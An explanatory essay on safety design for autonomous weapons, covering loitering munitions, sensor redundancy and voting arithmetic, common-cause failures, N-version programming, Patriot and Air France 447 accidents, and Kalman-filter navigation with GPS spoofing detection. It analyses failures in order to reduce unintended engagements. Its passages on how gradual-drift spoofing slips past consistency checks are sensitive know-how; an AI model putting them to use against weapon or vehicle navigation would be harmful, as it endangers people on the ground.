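# Redundant sensing and kill switches for autonomous weapons: designing for failure of navigation and classification

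## How an autonomous weapon senses, decides and fails

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The oldest examples, in use for decades, are guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire and drones that home in on enemy radars. Newer ones use cameras and machine learning to recognise vehicles. All of them depend on sensors to determine their own position and to identify what is in front of them, and either process can fail. A drone may drift off course and search the wrong district, or it may locate itself correctly but mistake an ambulance for an armoured car.

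Designers have two broad safeguards against such errors. One is redundancy, the use of several sensors whose readings are checked against one another. The other is a way to stop the weapon. An operator can send a stop command by radio, or the weapon can carry a monitor, a simple, separately checked part that tracks the main system and can override it.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

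The definition above comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a similar definition in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) and adds that, as a result, whoever launches such a weapon does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen.

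The American categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machinery is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a fire-and-forget missile, which steers itself to the tank a soldier has picked. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can break off the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles at close range. The standard example of an unsupervised autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that, once launched, finds and destroys radars without needing anyone to approve its choice of target.

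Under the directive, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, but much public argument overlooks this. That probably explains why the Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, while *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, described them a month later as a "half-century-old reality". ARI counts the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles. The list would be very short if it excluded supervised weapons.

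The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is harder to draw. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case this wording leaves open. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now search for tanks one at a time, it is doubtful that an operator has selected those tanks.

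Policy can also change a weapon's category without changing its hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can fly a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each engagement. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can pick and attack targets without an operator. Outsiders often cannot determine whether a weapon acted autonomously, and the Turkish company STM still disputes that its Kargu-2 drone did so in Libya. Since a rule or a software setting may be all that separates the categories, it seems prudent to judge a weapon's safeguards against its most autonomous mode.

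### One mission, from launch to attack

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it attacks, destroying itself in the process. Its mission has five steps: estimate position, search, detect, classify, and then engage or stop. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes two Israeli models that carry out these steps differently.

The Harpy's operator designates an area, and the drone flies there along a pre-programmed route or with GPS (here, any satellite navigation). It has to estimate its position throughout the flight, because everything later depends on that estimate. It begins to search when it reaches the area. Detection means that a sensor picks something out from the background, such as a warm patch, a moving shape or a radio pulse. Classification means deciding what kind of object it is. The Harpy does both with a radio receiver, comparing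 the radar signals it picks up with frequency bands that its crew specified in advance. If a signal matches, the Harpy can home in on the source and destroy it. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can abandon the attack and return to circling; the manufacturer advertises an endurance of nine hours.

The Harop, from the same company, carries a daylight and infrared camera and sends video to an operator, who directs it to the target area and selects a target on the screen. The operator can also abort the attack and try again with the same drone. Bode and Watts could not verify when armies run either weapon in autonomous or manual mode, and they rely heavily on the manufacturer's descriptions.

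The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar signal it is following disappears, but not if the radar keeps transmitting, even beside a hospital. The Harop's operator can call off an attack if a bystander comes into view, provided that the video is clear and the link holds.

The Harpy's method of classification is also about as simple as possible. In 2019 the ICRC found that autonomous weapons in service generally used similar rules, written by programmers. A weapon that must tell a tank from a lorry by camera usually needs a classifier trained on example pictures, and nobody can tell from its code how it will classify a picture unlike those examples.

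### The sensors

The table covers seven kinds of sensor. Jamming, in the last column, means drowning out a signal with noise, while spoofing means replacing it with a false one.

| Sensor | What it measures | Emits a signal? | What blinds or deceives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light: shape, colour, movement | No | Darkness, glare, fog and smoke; camouflage and dummy vehicles |
| Infrared camera | Heat radiation from objects | No | Fog and heavy rain; ground as warm as the target; other hot objects |
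| Microphone | Sound and, with several microphones, its direction | No | Wind, echoes and the weapon's own engine; similar or recorded sounds |
| GPS | Position and time, from satellite signals | No, it only receives | Jamming and spoofing; buildings and hills that block or reflect the signal |
| Lidar | Distance, from laser pulses, as a three-dimensional picture | Yes, laser light | Fog, rain and dust; mirror-like or very dark surfaces; false pulses |
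| Radar | Distance, direction and speed, from radio echoes | Yes, radio waves | Jamming; echoes from ground or sea; decoys that return a strong echo |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rotation, from accelerometers and gyroscopes | No | Little from outside; its own error grows with time, faster after a poor starting estimate |

Few weapons carry all seven sensors. Bode and Watts found that loitering munitions generally have a daylight camera and an infrared camera, and that those designed to attack radars have a radio seeker in addition to the cameras or in place of them. Some also have a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to a single point but doesn't produce an image.

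Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they work at night and measure distance directly, but an opponent can detect the emissions. A camera emits no signal but depends on available light. The inertial unit needs neither light nor any outside signal, which makes it hard to deceive. However, it cannot detect drift in its estimates on its own.

The last column also shows why the number of sensors is a poor measure of safety. Thick fog degrades the camera, the infrared camera and the lidar together. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several supposedly independent parts.

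### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines failure as any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or any inability to perform as intended, so a weapon can fail without a part breaking. The causes it lists include malfunctions, software errors, human error, poor interaction between people and machine, degraded communications, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

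Under this definition, a weapon can fail even when every component works. If it fires at a decoy, it has failed, although the sensor measured correctly and the software ran as written. Testing components individually will not find such failures. The word "perceived" means that it also counts as a failure when an operator wrongly concludes that a working weapon is lost, and the operator may well shut it down.

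The directive is chiefly meant to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department of Defense wants the probability and consequences of such engagements reduced to acceptable levels, not to zero, while the weapon still does its job. It expressly rejects achieving this by never engaging at all. The definition does not specify what levels are acceptable.

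### How a navigation error becomes a classification error

A weapon's position affects which target it identifies, although engineers often assign navigation and identification to separate parts of the weapon. For example, a fire-and-forget missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous because its users follow procedures meant to ensure that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those the operator selected. If the missile arrives somewhere else, the seeker has different objects in view, and the operator's choice no longer determines what the missile hits.

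The effect is large even when the classifier works exactly as well in the wrong place as in the right one. Take a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly labels 2 per cent of other vehicles as tanks. (These figures are invented; the reasoning is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.) Suppose that in the intended area half of all vehicles are tanks. Among 1,000 vehicles the classifier then raises 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alarms are right. Now let a navigation error carry the weapon over a town with one tank among 1,000 vehicles. The classifier raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 20 false ones:

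correct share = 0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5 per cent

More than nine in ten alarms are now triggered by something other than a tank, although the classifier has not changed. Its good record depended partly on where it operated, which the navigation system determined.

In practice the classifier is likely to get worse too. Machine-learning systems lose accuracy, often quickly, on inputs that don't resemble their training data. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly on pictures of Germany or Russia because the landscapes differ. ARI doesn't estimate how much accuracy would fall, but notes that such a model keeps giving confident answers even when they are wrong. Accuracy can also fall without any navigation error. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, note that a long war changes the environment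 in which a system was trained, and that armies change their uniforms.

A bad position estimate can also disable a geofence, a safeguard that sets a boundary on the map that the weapon must not cross or must not attack beyond. The weapon compares the boundary with its own position estimate, so if that estimate is off by five kilometres, the fence is in effect off by five kilometres too.

### Reliability and predictability

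Reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability measures how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The ICRC draws this distinction, and regards reliability as a concern in every complex machine and predictability as a special difficulty of autonomous ones. A Harpy in perfect working order would be highly reliable, but its crew would still not know which radar it was going to strike, or when. A batch of simple shells with one dud in ten is unreliable, but it is fairly predictable where the working ones will land.

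The ICRC splits predictability again, into knowing how a system works and knowing what the outcome will be. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why a given input led to a given action. ARI acknowledges that they have still caused tragic accidents. A learned classifier removes even the knowledge of how the system works. If a weapon can be triggered by its surroundings, those surroundings also limit how well anyone can predict the outcome.

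Extra sensors mainly improve reliability. To make the outcome more predictable, commanders have to narrow the weapon's task and limit where and when it may act. Limits on area depend on navigation, because an error in the weapon's estimated position can take it outside the permitted area.

### Failing safe, carrying on, and the cost of stopping

A system can be designed to respond to failure in two ways. A fail-safe system enters its least harmful state, as a lift does when its cable breaks and its brakes grip. A fail-operational system keeps working, as an airliner does when one of its several flight computers stops. Fail-operational design requires redundancy, because another part must take over the work of the one that failed. Designers often combine the two approaches, so that the system keeps working after a first failure and stops safely after a second. A loitering munition that loses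 GPS might continue on its inertial unit and camera, then abort the attack if the camera also becomes unusable.

The least harmful state for a weapon is not obvious. A drone in the air cannot simply switch off, because it carries a warhead and has to come down somewhere. But calling off its attack usually has little downside, because the target survives for now and the drone may be able to circle and try again. The downside is greater when an opponent jams communications. ARI accepts that autonomy then determines whether a weapon continues its mission or goes inert, and adds that nobody can call the weapon back under those conditions.

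For a defensive weapon, shutting down can be more dangerous than continuing to fire. If a ship's gun stops firing when a missile is seconds away, the missile will hit the ship and kill members of the crew. If a monitor shut the gun down because of a false alarm, the safeguard caused the loss. But if the gun keeps firing on bad data, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft. The same degree of doubt that should turn back an attack drone may therefore be tolerable in a gun defending a crowded ship, so no single shutdown rule will suit both. ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but its proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems.

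## Why several sensors fail less often than one, and when they do not

A drone with one altimeter has to accept its reading. With two, the drone's computer can detect a conflict, but if one shows 300 metres and the other 500, it can't tell from the readings which is wrong. It can stop relying on height, or act on whichever figure is safer to believe. A third altimeter lets the computer take a vote. If two show 300 metres, it discards the 500 and carries on. Two sensors may therefore be enough for a weapon that aborts when something is wrong, but a weapon that has to keep working needs at least three.

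### The arithmetic of voting

The benefit of a vote is easy to calculate if the sensors fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. Let p be the probability that a sensor is wrong at a given moment. A two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two sensors are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

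At p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000297 + 0.000001, or about 0.0003. The vote is wrong about once in 3,400 readings, compared with once in 100 for a single sensor.

A majority vote among three sensors only helps if each sensor is right more than half the time. If each fails independently in half of cases, so does the vote. If each fails in 60 per cent of cases, the vote fails in 65 per cent, which is worse than using one sensor. A camera in thick smoke may well be that poor, even if its average accuracy over a year of trials is excellent.

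### Failures that strike every sensor at once

Independence is a strong assumption. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each sensor's failures comes from causes that disable all the sensors together. The remaining failures are independent, so approximately

P(vote fails) ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 10 per cent, shared causes contribute 0.001 to the vote's failure probability and independent failures about 0.00024, for a total of about 0.0012. The vote now fails four times as often as it would if all failures were independent, and its improvement over a single sensor falls from 34-fold to eightfold. Shared causes account for about four-fifths of the remaining failures. Better sensors don't solve this, because at p = 0.001 voting brings only about a tenfold improvement with the same 10 per cent share, compared with 330-fold if failures were independent.

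Ten per cent may be too low. A checklist of about 40 questions in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives a common-cause share of between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors, according to Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They propose 15 per cent for gas detectors, fire detectors and process transmitters, where an industry handbook had assumed 6 or 7. At 15 per cent, the vote fails with probability 0.0017.

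The field data are limited, however. The reviewers found 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters that had gone unnoticed until a test or an emergency. Thirteen of these failures came from three events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. The portion of failures attributed to a shared cause is 13, 18 or 24 per cent, depending on the formula. The data also come from industrial instruments, which nobody is trying to defeat. In war, an opponent looks for ways to make several sensors fail at once, and a jammer that drowns out one GPS receiver will usually drown out an identical one beside it.

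The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor in the group, but two of the three transmitter events affected only two instruments each. Two failures are enough to defeat a two-out-of-three vote. Rausand adds that the model holds the total failure rate constant, so protecting sensors from a shared cause appears in the model to make their independent failures more frequent.

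Sensors can also fail together without any single event that breaks them. Suppose, with invented figures, that three sensors work perfectly in clear air, but in fog each is wrong half the time, independently of the other two. If there is fog on 2 per cent of missions, each sensor has an average failure rate of 1 per cent. A majority vote among the three also fails half the time in fog, so the two extra sensors do not lower the average failure rate. The sensors' average failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a vote will fail unless one also knows whether the sensors tend to fail on the same missions.

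### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, shows how one cause can disable three sensors. Airliners derive their airspeed from pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each with its own heating control and its own computer, and the autopilot's computers reject a source that differs too much from the other two. But all three probes were exposed to the same air, and ice crystals probably obstructed them. The speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and moments later the speed on the standby instrument fell too.

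The comparison detected the problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the air data, as its designers intended, and the autopilot disconnected. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says that French investigators attributed the accident to the inconsistent airspeeds and then to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The two copilots remarked that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Within four and a half minutes, the aircraft pitched up, climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

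The A330's inertial units measure its attitude and ground speed without using the pitot probes, and a crew can fly for a while on a known combination of pitch and engine thrust. The autopilot's designers could leave flying in this way to the pilots. An autonomous weapon out of contact has nobody to take over, so its designers must decide before launch what it will do when a vote among its sensors fails.

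### Different sensors or more of them

In the beta-factor formula, shared failures keep the failure probability from falling below βp, which is 0.001 in the example, however many identical sensors vote. Going from three sensors to five, with a majority of three, lowers the probability only from 0.00124 to 0.00101. Keeping three sensors but halving the shared portion of failures, to 5 per cent, lowers it to 0.00077. This favours diversity, which is redundancy through methods that work on different principles. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) notes that the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 backup generators in 2011. One tsunami came over the flood walls and disabled 12 of them.

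Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to the same cause. He recommends finding coupling factors by looking for similarities in hardware, software, staff, procedures or location. Three identical cameras share nearly all of these. A camera, a radar and an inertial unit measure different things, but they may still run on one battery, send their data through one processor and have been calibrated by the same technician. Thick fog can also make sensors of different kinds fail together.

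Hauge and colleagues note that diversity also makes mistakes more likely, because the more types of device a site has, the less often a technician works on each. They consider diversity most useful where one measuring principle works poorly as conditions change, and less useful for equipment that behaves much the same in all conditions. It therefore seems most useful for a weapon that must work by day and night, in rain and in dust.

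The larger difficulty is that a vote needs comparable outputs. Three altimeters all give a height in metres, so a computer only needs a tolerance for how far apart two readings may be before they count as a conflict. If the tolerance is too tight, ordinary noise will trigger alarms, and if it is too loose, a faulty sensor will pass. But a camera may produce the label "tank" while a radar produces a distance, a speed and an echo strength. Software must either convert each output into an answer to the same question, such as whether the object is a target, or combine them as evidence using Bayes' rule. The conversion software may become a shared component, and a mistake in it can corrupt every vote.

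### Programs written independently

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Researchers have disputed for 40 years whether separate teams can write software that fails independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The programs had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level.

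Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's programming was casual and its testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had published no test of independence for their own programs. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, using methods close to UCLA's, had already confirmed the finding. The reply is convincing on this point, because independence is a statistical property that a count of faults cannot establish.

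An objection that matters more for weapons came from a former student of Avizienis, who argued that a vote goes wrong only when a majority of versions make similar errors. If they err differently, the voter finds no majority and gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. They are surely right about missile-defence programs, but for an attack drone, no answer can mean no attack, which is often the harmless outcome.

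Knight and Leveson's figures show that voting helps. Votes among three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single versions. Because the versions shared some failures, this rate was still some 25 times higher than the roughly 0.0000015 expected if they had failed independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the question as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

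*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language did little to prevent this mistake. Among the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

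Voting still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the technique is useful, but one bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which is about 173 without it. Voting was very good at eliminating a lone outlier but much less effective against a mistake that many programs shared. Three target classifiers trained on the same pictures would probably show the same pattern.

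### Who must agree before the weapon attacks

A weapon can err by attacking something that is not a target or by letting a real target go, and the voting rule determines which error becomes rarer. The table uses the classifier figures from the earlier example. Each of three sensors recognises 95 per cent of targets and mistakes 2 per cent of other objects for targets. The last two columns assume that all three sensors share 10 per cent of the errors of each kind.

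| Rule for attacking | Non-targets attacked, independent errors | Targets missed, independent errors | Non-targets attacked, some errors shared | Targets missed, some errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 5.9% | 0.01% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.12% | 0.7% | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| All three must agree | 0.0008% | 14.3% | 0.20% | 13.3% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates unintended engagements but misses one target in seven. However, a decoy that looks, moves and radiates heat like a tank can fool all three sensors. When the sensors share some of their errors, the proportion of non-targets attacked under unanimity rises 250-fold, from 0.0008 to 0.20 per cent. Unanimity is then only slightly safer than a majority and still misses far more targets. Before accepting a high miss rate in return for safety,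 a commander should therefore ask how differently the sensors fail.

A rule that any sensor may veto an attack sounds like the same thing, since unanimity already gives each sensor a veto. The two differ when a sensor has nothing to report. Under an all-must-agree rule, a camera blinded by smoke blocks the attack. Under a veto rule the blinded camera raises no objection, and the weapon attacks on the evidence of the others. A veto can also operate throughout the approach, and then false objections accumulate. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly objects in one check out of 1,000, and the weapon checks once a second for a minute. The probability of a needless abort is

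1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16.5 per cent

compared with about 6 per cent for a single sensor.

Industrial engineers make a similar trade-off. Hauge and colleagues call a failure dangerous if it can leave a safety device unable to act, and safe if at worst it shuts down production needlessly. A needless abort usually does little harm for an attack drone, so a strict rule suits it, preferably one that counts a blinded sensor as a vote against attacking. A majority rule is better for a ship's gun, because missing one missile in seven would be unacceptable.

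### Whether safeguards cause accidents of their own

The calculations above assume that the voter never fails. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, the failure probability in the beta-factor example rises from 0.0012 to 0.0022. If it fails once in 100, the two extra sensors bring no benefit. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues more broadly in *Normal Accidents* that every added safeguard is another part that can fail, and that it can interact with the rest of the system in ways its designers did not foresee. He considers occasional accidents inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure can spread before anyone can step in.

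Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left their valve closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have revealed it. An automatic relief valve meant to protect the reactor then became one of the main causes of the accident. It opened as pressure rose, but stuck open and let out a third of the cooling water. Its indicator light failed, and the operators, with some 2,000 alarms in the control room, took two hours and 20 minutes to find the open valve.

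Scharre applies the argument to autonomous weapons and concludes that they are harder to keep safe than a power station. Operators may not be able to intervene in time, an opponent looks for weaknesses, and every weapon of the same type shares the same flaws. A fault that would cause the loss of one aircraft could instead make a whole fleet attack the wrong targets. He argues that better design and testing can reduce the risk but never remove it, and he wants a person kept in the process as a fail-safe wherever possible. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, who worked as an analyst for the US Joint Staff, agrees that operational risk grows with complexity but still calls for safeguards and fail-safes. The two positions are compatible if each safeguard prevents more failures than it introduces, which is easier to achieve with simple safeguards.

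Research on high-reliability organisations supports a more hopeful view. From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which run complex, tightly coupled systems yet have few serious accidents. The researchers credit working practices such as constant training, reporting small errors before they grow, and assigning several people to watch the same operation. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. On this view, redundancy works provided that an attentive organisation maintains it.

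On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software mistook the aircraft for a missile, the system that identifies friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. Scharre counts the software, the identification system and the operator as three independent safeguards, but the operator was hardly independent of the software. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification system performed poorly, but nobody had fixed it. A high-reliability organisation might have prevented this accident.

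The second incident fits Perrow better, because the failure occurred in a step that a safety rule had added. After the Tornado was lost, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operator brought the system to ready. The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was still set to fire automatically, and it shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing the pilot.

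The Berkeley findings are less reassuring about a weapon that operates out of contact. Good habits can improve testing, maintenance and the choice of missions, but after launch no crew is watching for the small oddities that experienced people notice.

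## Navigation: combining GPS, inertial units, cameras and lidar

Navigation systems usually detect inconsistent sensor readings with a Kalman filter, which predicts the weapon's position, compares the prediction with the readings and corrects the estimate. Most designs start with an inertial unit and GPS because they compensate for each other's weaknesses. The inertial unit updates many times a second but drifts, while GPS updates less often but its error does not grow with time. When GPS is jammed, another source has to supply the corrections.

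### Why an inertial unit drifts

An accelerometer measures acceleration. The navigation computer adds this up over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position, so any constant error in the accelerometer (a bias) passes through both sums. For a bias b and a time t since the last good fix,

position error = ½bt²

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravitational acceleration, or about 0.0098 metres per second squared, causes a position error of about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

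Gyroscope errors grow faster still. The computer uses the gyroscopes to work out which way is down, so that it can subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings. A gyroscope bias ω tilts the computed vertical by an angle ωt, and a small part of gravity, gωt, then looks like sideways acceleration. Adding it up twice gives

position error = gωt³/6

with ω in radians per second. A bias of one degree per hour causes an error of only 1.7 metres after one minute, but 1.7 kilometres after ten. Both formulas hold for roughly the first ten minutes. On longer flights the curvature of the Earth turns part of the growth into a slow swing with a period of 84 minutes, although a gyroscope bias still carries the estimate steadily away.

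With better instruments, position error still grows, but more slowly. In *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) flew a high-end unit with an initial accelerometer bias below a ten-thousandth of g, which by the first formula gives a position error of less than 180 metres after ten minutes. After a 365-kilometre flight, the unit's position was off by 19.3 kilometres, even with help from the aircraft's airspeed sensor. With a three-dimensional velocity measurement instead of airspeed, the error on the same route was 319 metres. Wind probably explains much of the difference, since an airspeed sensor cannot measure the movement of the air.

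Another aircraft, surveying near Ottawa, carried a navigation-grade inertial unit whose position was off by between 92 metres and 2.2 kilometres when the test segments began, according to *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026). Small drones usually carry much less accurate units. Burgess (2026), in *ANELLO Photonics Miniaturizes Navigation Systems for Unmanned Systems*, writes that the best fibre-optic gyroscopes are impractical for small expendable drones because of their size, power consumption and price. His source is a company that sells a chip-sized alternative, but a weapon built to destroy itself will almost certainly not carry the kind of gyroscopes used in submarines.

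### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The filter keeps a best estimate of each quantity it tracks and a variance, the square of the typical error. Let x be the drone's estimated distance along its route and P the variance of that estimate. The inertial unit measures the distance u that the drone has moved since, with variance Q, and GPS then gives a position z, with variance R. The filter then takes four steps.

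1. Predict: x⁻ = x + u and P⁻ = P + Q
2. Compare: y = z − x⁻ and S = P⁻ + R
3. Weight: K = P⁻ / S
4. Correct: new x = x⁻ + Ky and new P = (1 − K)P⁻

The gap y is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and S is its expected variance. The weight K lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the prediction is poor and GPS is good, so the estimate moves most of the way to the GPS position, and close to 0 when GPS is poor, so the estimate hardly moves.

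A drone estimates that it is 1,000 metres along its route, with a typical error of 6 metres, so P = 36. Over the next ten seconds, the inertial unit measures 500 metres of travel and adds 28 to the variance. The predicted position is then 1,500 metres, with a variance of 64, or a typical error of 8 metres. GPS, with a typical error of 6 metres, gives 1,510 metres. The gap is 10 metres, S is 64 + 36 = 100 and K is 0.64. The corrected estimate is 1,506.4 metres. Its variance is 0.36 × 64 ≈ 23, a typical error of 4.8 metres, which is smaller than that of either the inertial prediction or the GPS reading.

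Real filters do the same with matrices. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) describes one that tracks a drone's position and velocity by combining fast inertial predictions with slower GPS corrections. Many filters also use good GPS data to estimate the biases of the accelerometers and gyroscopes. They subtract these biases, so the inertial unit drifts more slowly after jamming begins than its specification would suggest.

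### How the filter exposes a bad sensor

The same arithmetic can show whether a GPS reading is plausible. In the example, S is 100, so a gap of √100 = 10 metres is typical. If GPS had given 1,550 metres, the gap would have been 50 metres, five times the typical size. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap that large occurs less than once in a million readings. The filter would discard the reading and keep using its prediction.

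A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets larger errors through. If the filter rejects everything beyond three times the typical gap, it also rejects 0.27 per cent of good readings, or about ten an hour at one check per second. At five times the typical gap, a false alarm comes about once in 20 days, but in the example an error of almost 50 metres gets through. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes researchers who set the threshold from the false-alarm rate they were willing to accept. The gap reliably exceeded that threshold on three phones exposed to a strong spoofing signal. It also grew without a spoofer when the satellite signals were weak or bounced off surroundings. A drone flying low between buildings would meet both conditions, so its designers cannot treat every large gap as an attack.

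A large gap shows that the prediction and the measurement disagree, but not which of them is wrong, as with the two altimeters. Suppose the inertial unit has drifted 50 metres, but the filter's variances are set too low and it assumes a typical error of only 2 metres. The expected gap is then about 6 metres, and a correct GPS reading differs from the prediction by about eight times that. The filter rejects the reading, and its position error keeps growing while its estimated error stays low. Engineers therefore need realistic values of Q and R, which they have to obtain from flight data.

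GPS receivers also check their own measurements. A receiver needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A fifth satellite provides a surplus measurement that lets the receiver detect a faulty signal, and a sixth lets it identify and exclude that signal. Aviation engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. It works well against a defective satellite but offers little protection against a spoofer that imitates all the satellites at once, because the false signals are consistent with one another.

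Other checks examine the signals themselves. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofing transmitter sends all its signals from one place, so the two produce different patterns of signal strength at a tilted antenna. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a check of this kind that needs only the strength readings an ordinary receiver already produces. Alternatives include multi-element antennas and cryptographic authentication, which both tend to cost more. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, but a jammer can still drown them out.

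### False signals that grow slowly

The consistency test is good at catching jumps but much weaker against what *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) calls gradual drift, in which false readings slowly lead a vehicle away from its true path. In the fourth step, the filter moves its estimate towards GPS after each reading, so the next prediction already contains part of the false displacement and the next false reading looks plausible. In effect, the test measures how quickly the error is changing, so the total error can reach several hundred metres without producing a single large gap between prediction and reading.

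An inertial unit that has been corrected by GPS is no longer a fully independent check on GPS. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* notes that in aviation, spoofing has also corrupted the inertial reference system, because that system takes periodic updates from GPS. The two sensors work on different physical principles, but the software that combines them exposes them to a common-cause failure.

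One remedy is to average many readings. In a filter that is working properly, the squared gap divided by S averages 1. A single value of 1.5 is unremarkable, but an average of 1.5 over 100 readings is about three and a half standard errors too high, which would seldom happen by chance. Averaging delays detection, however. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022), which proposes a more sensitive method, reports that one earlier detector of this type needed 15 seconds to catch a fairly obvious attack and that another, built for road vehicles with cheap inertial units, needed three minutes. A drone cruising at 180 kilometres an hour covers nine kilometres in three minutes. Even when the test works, it protects only the estimate, and in simulations Panda found that passing it does not guarantee a safe mission.

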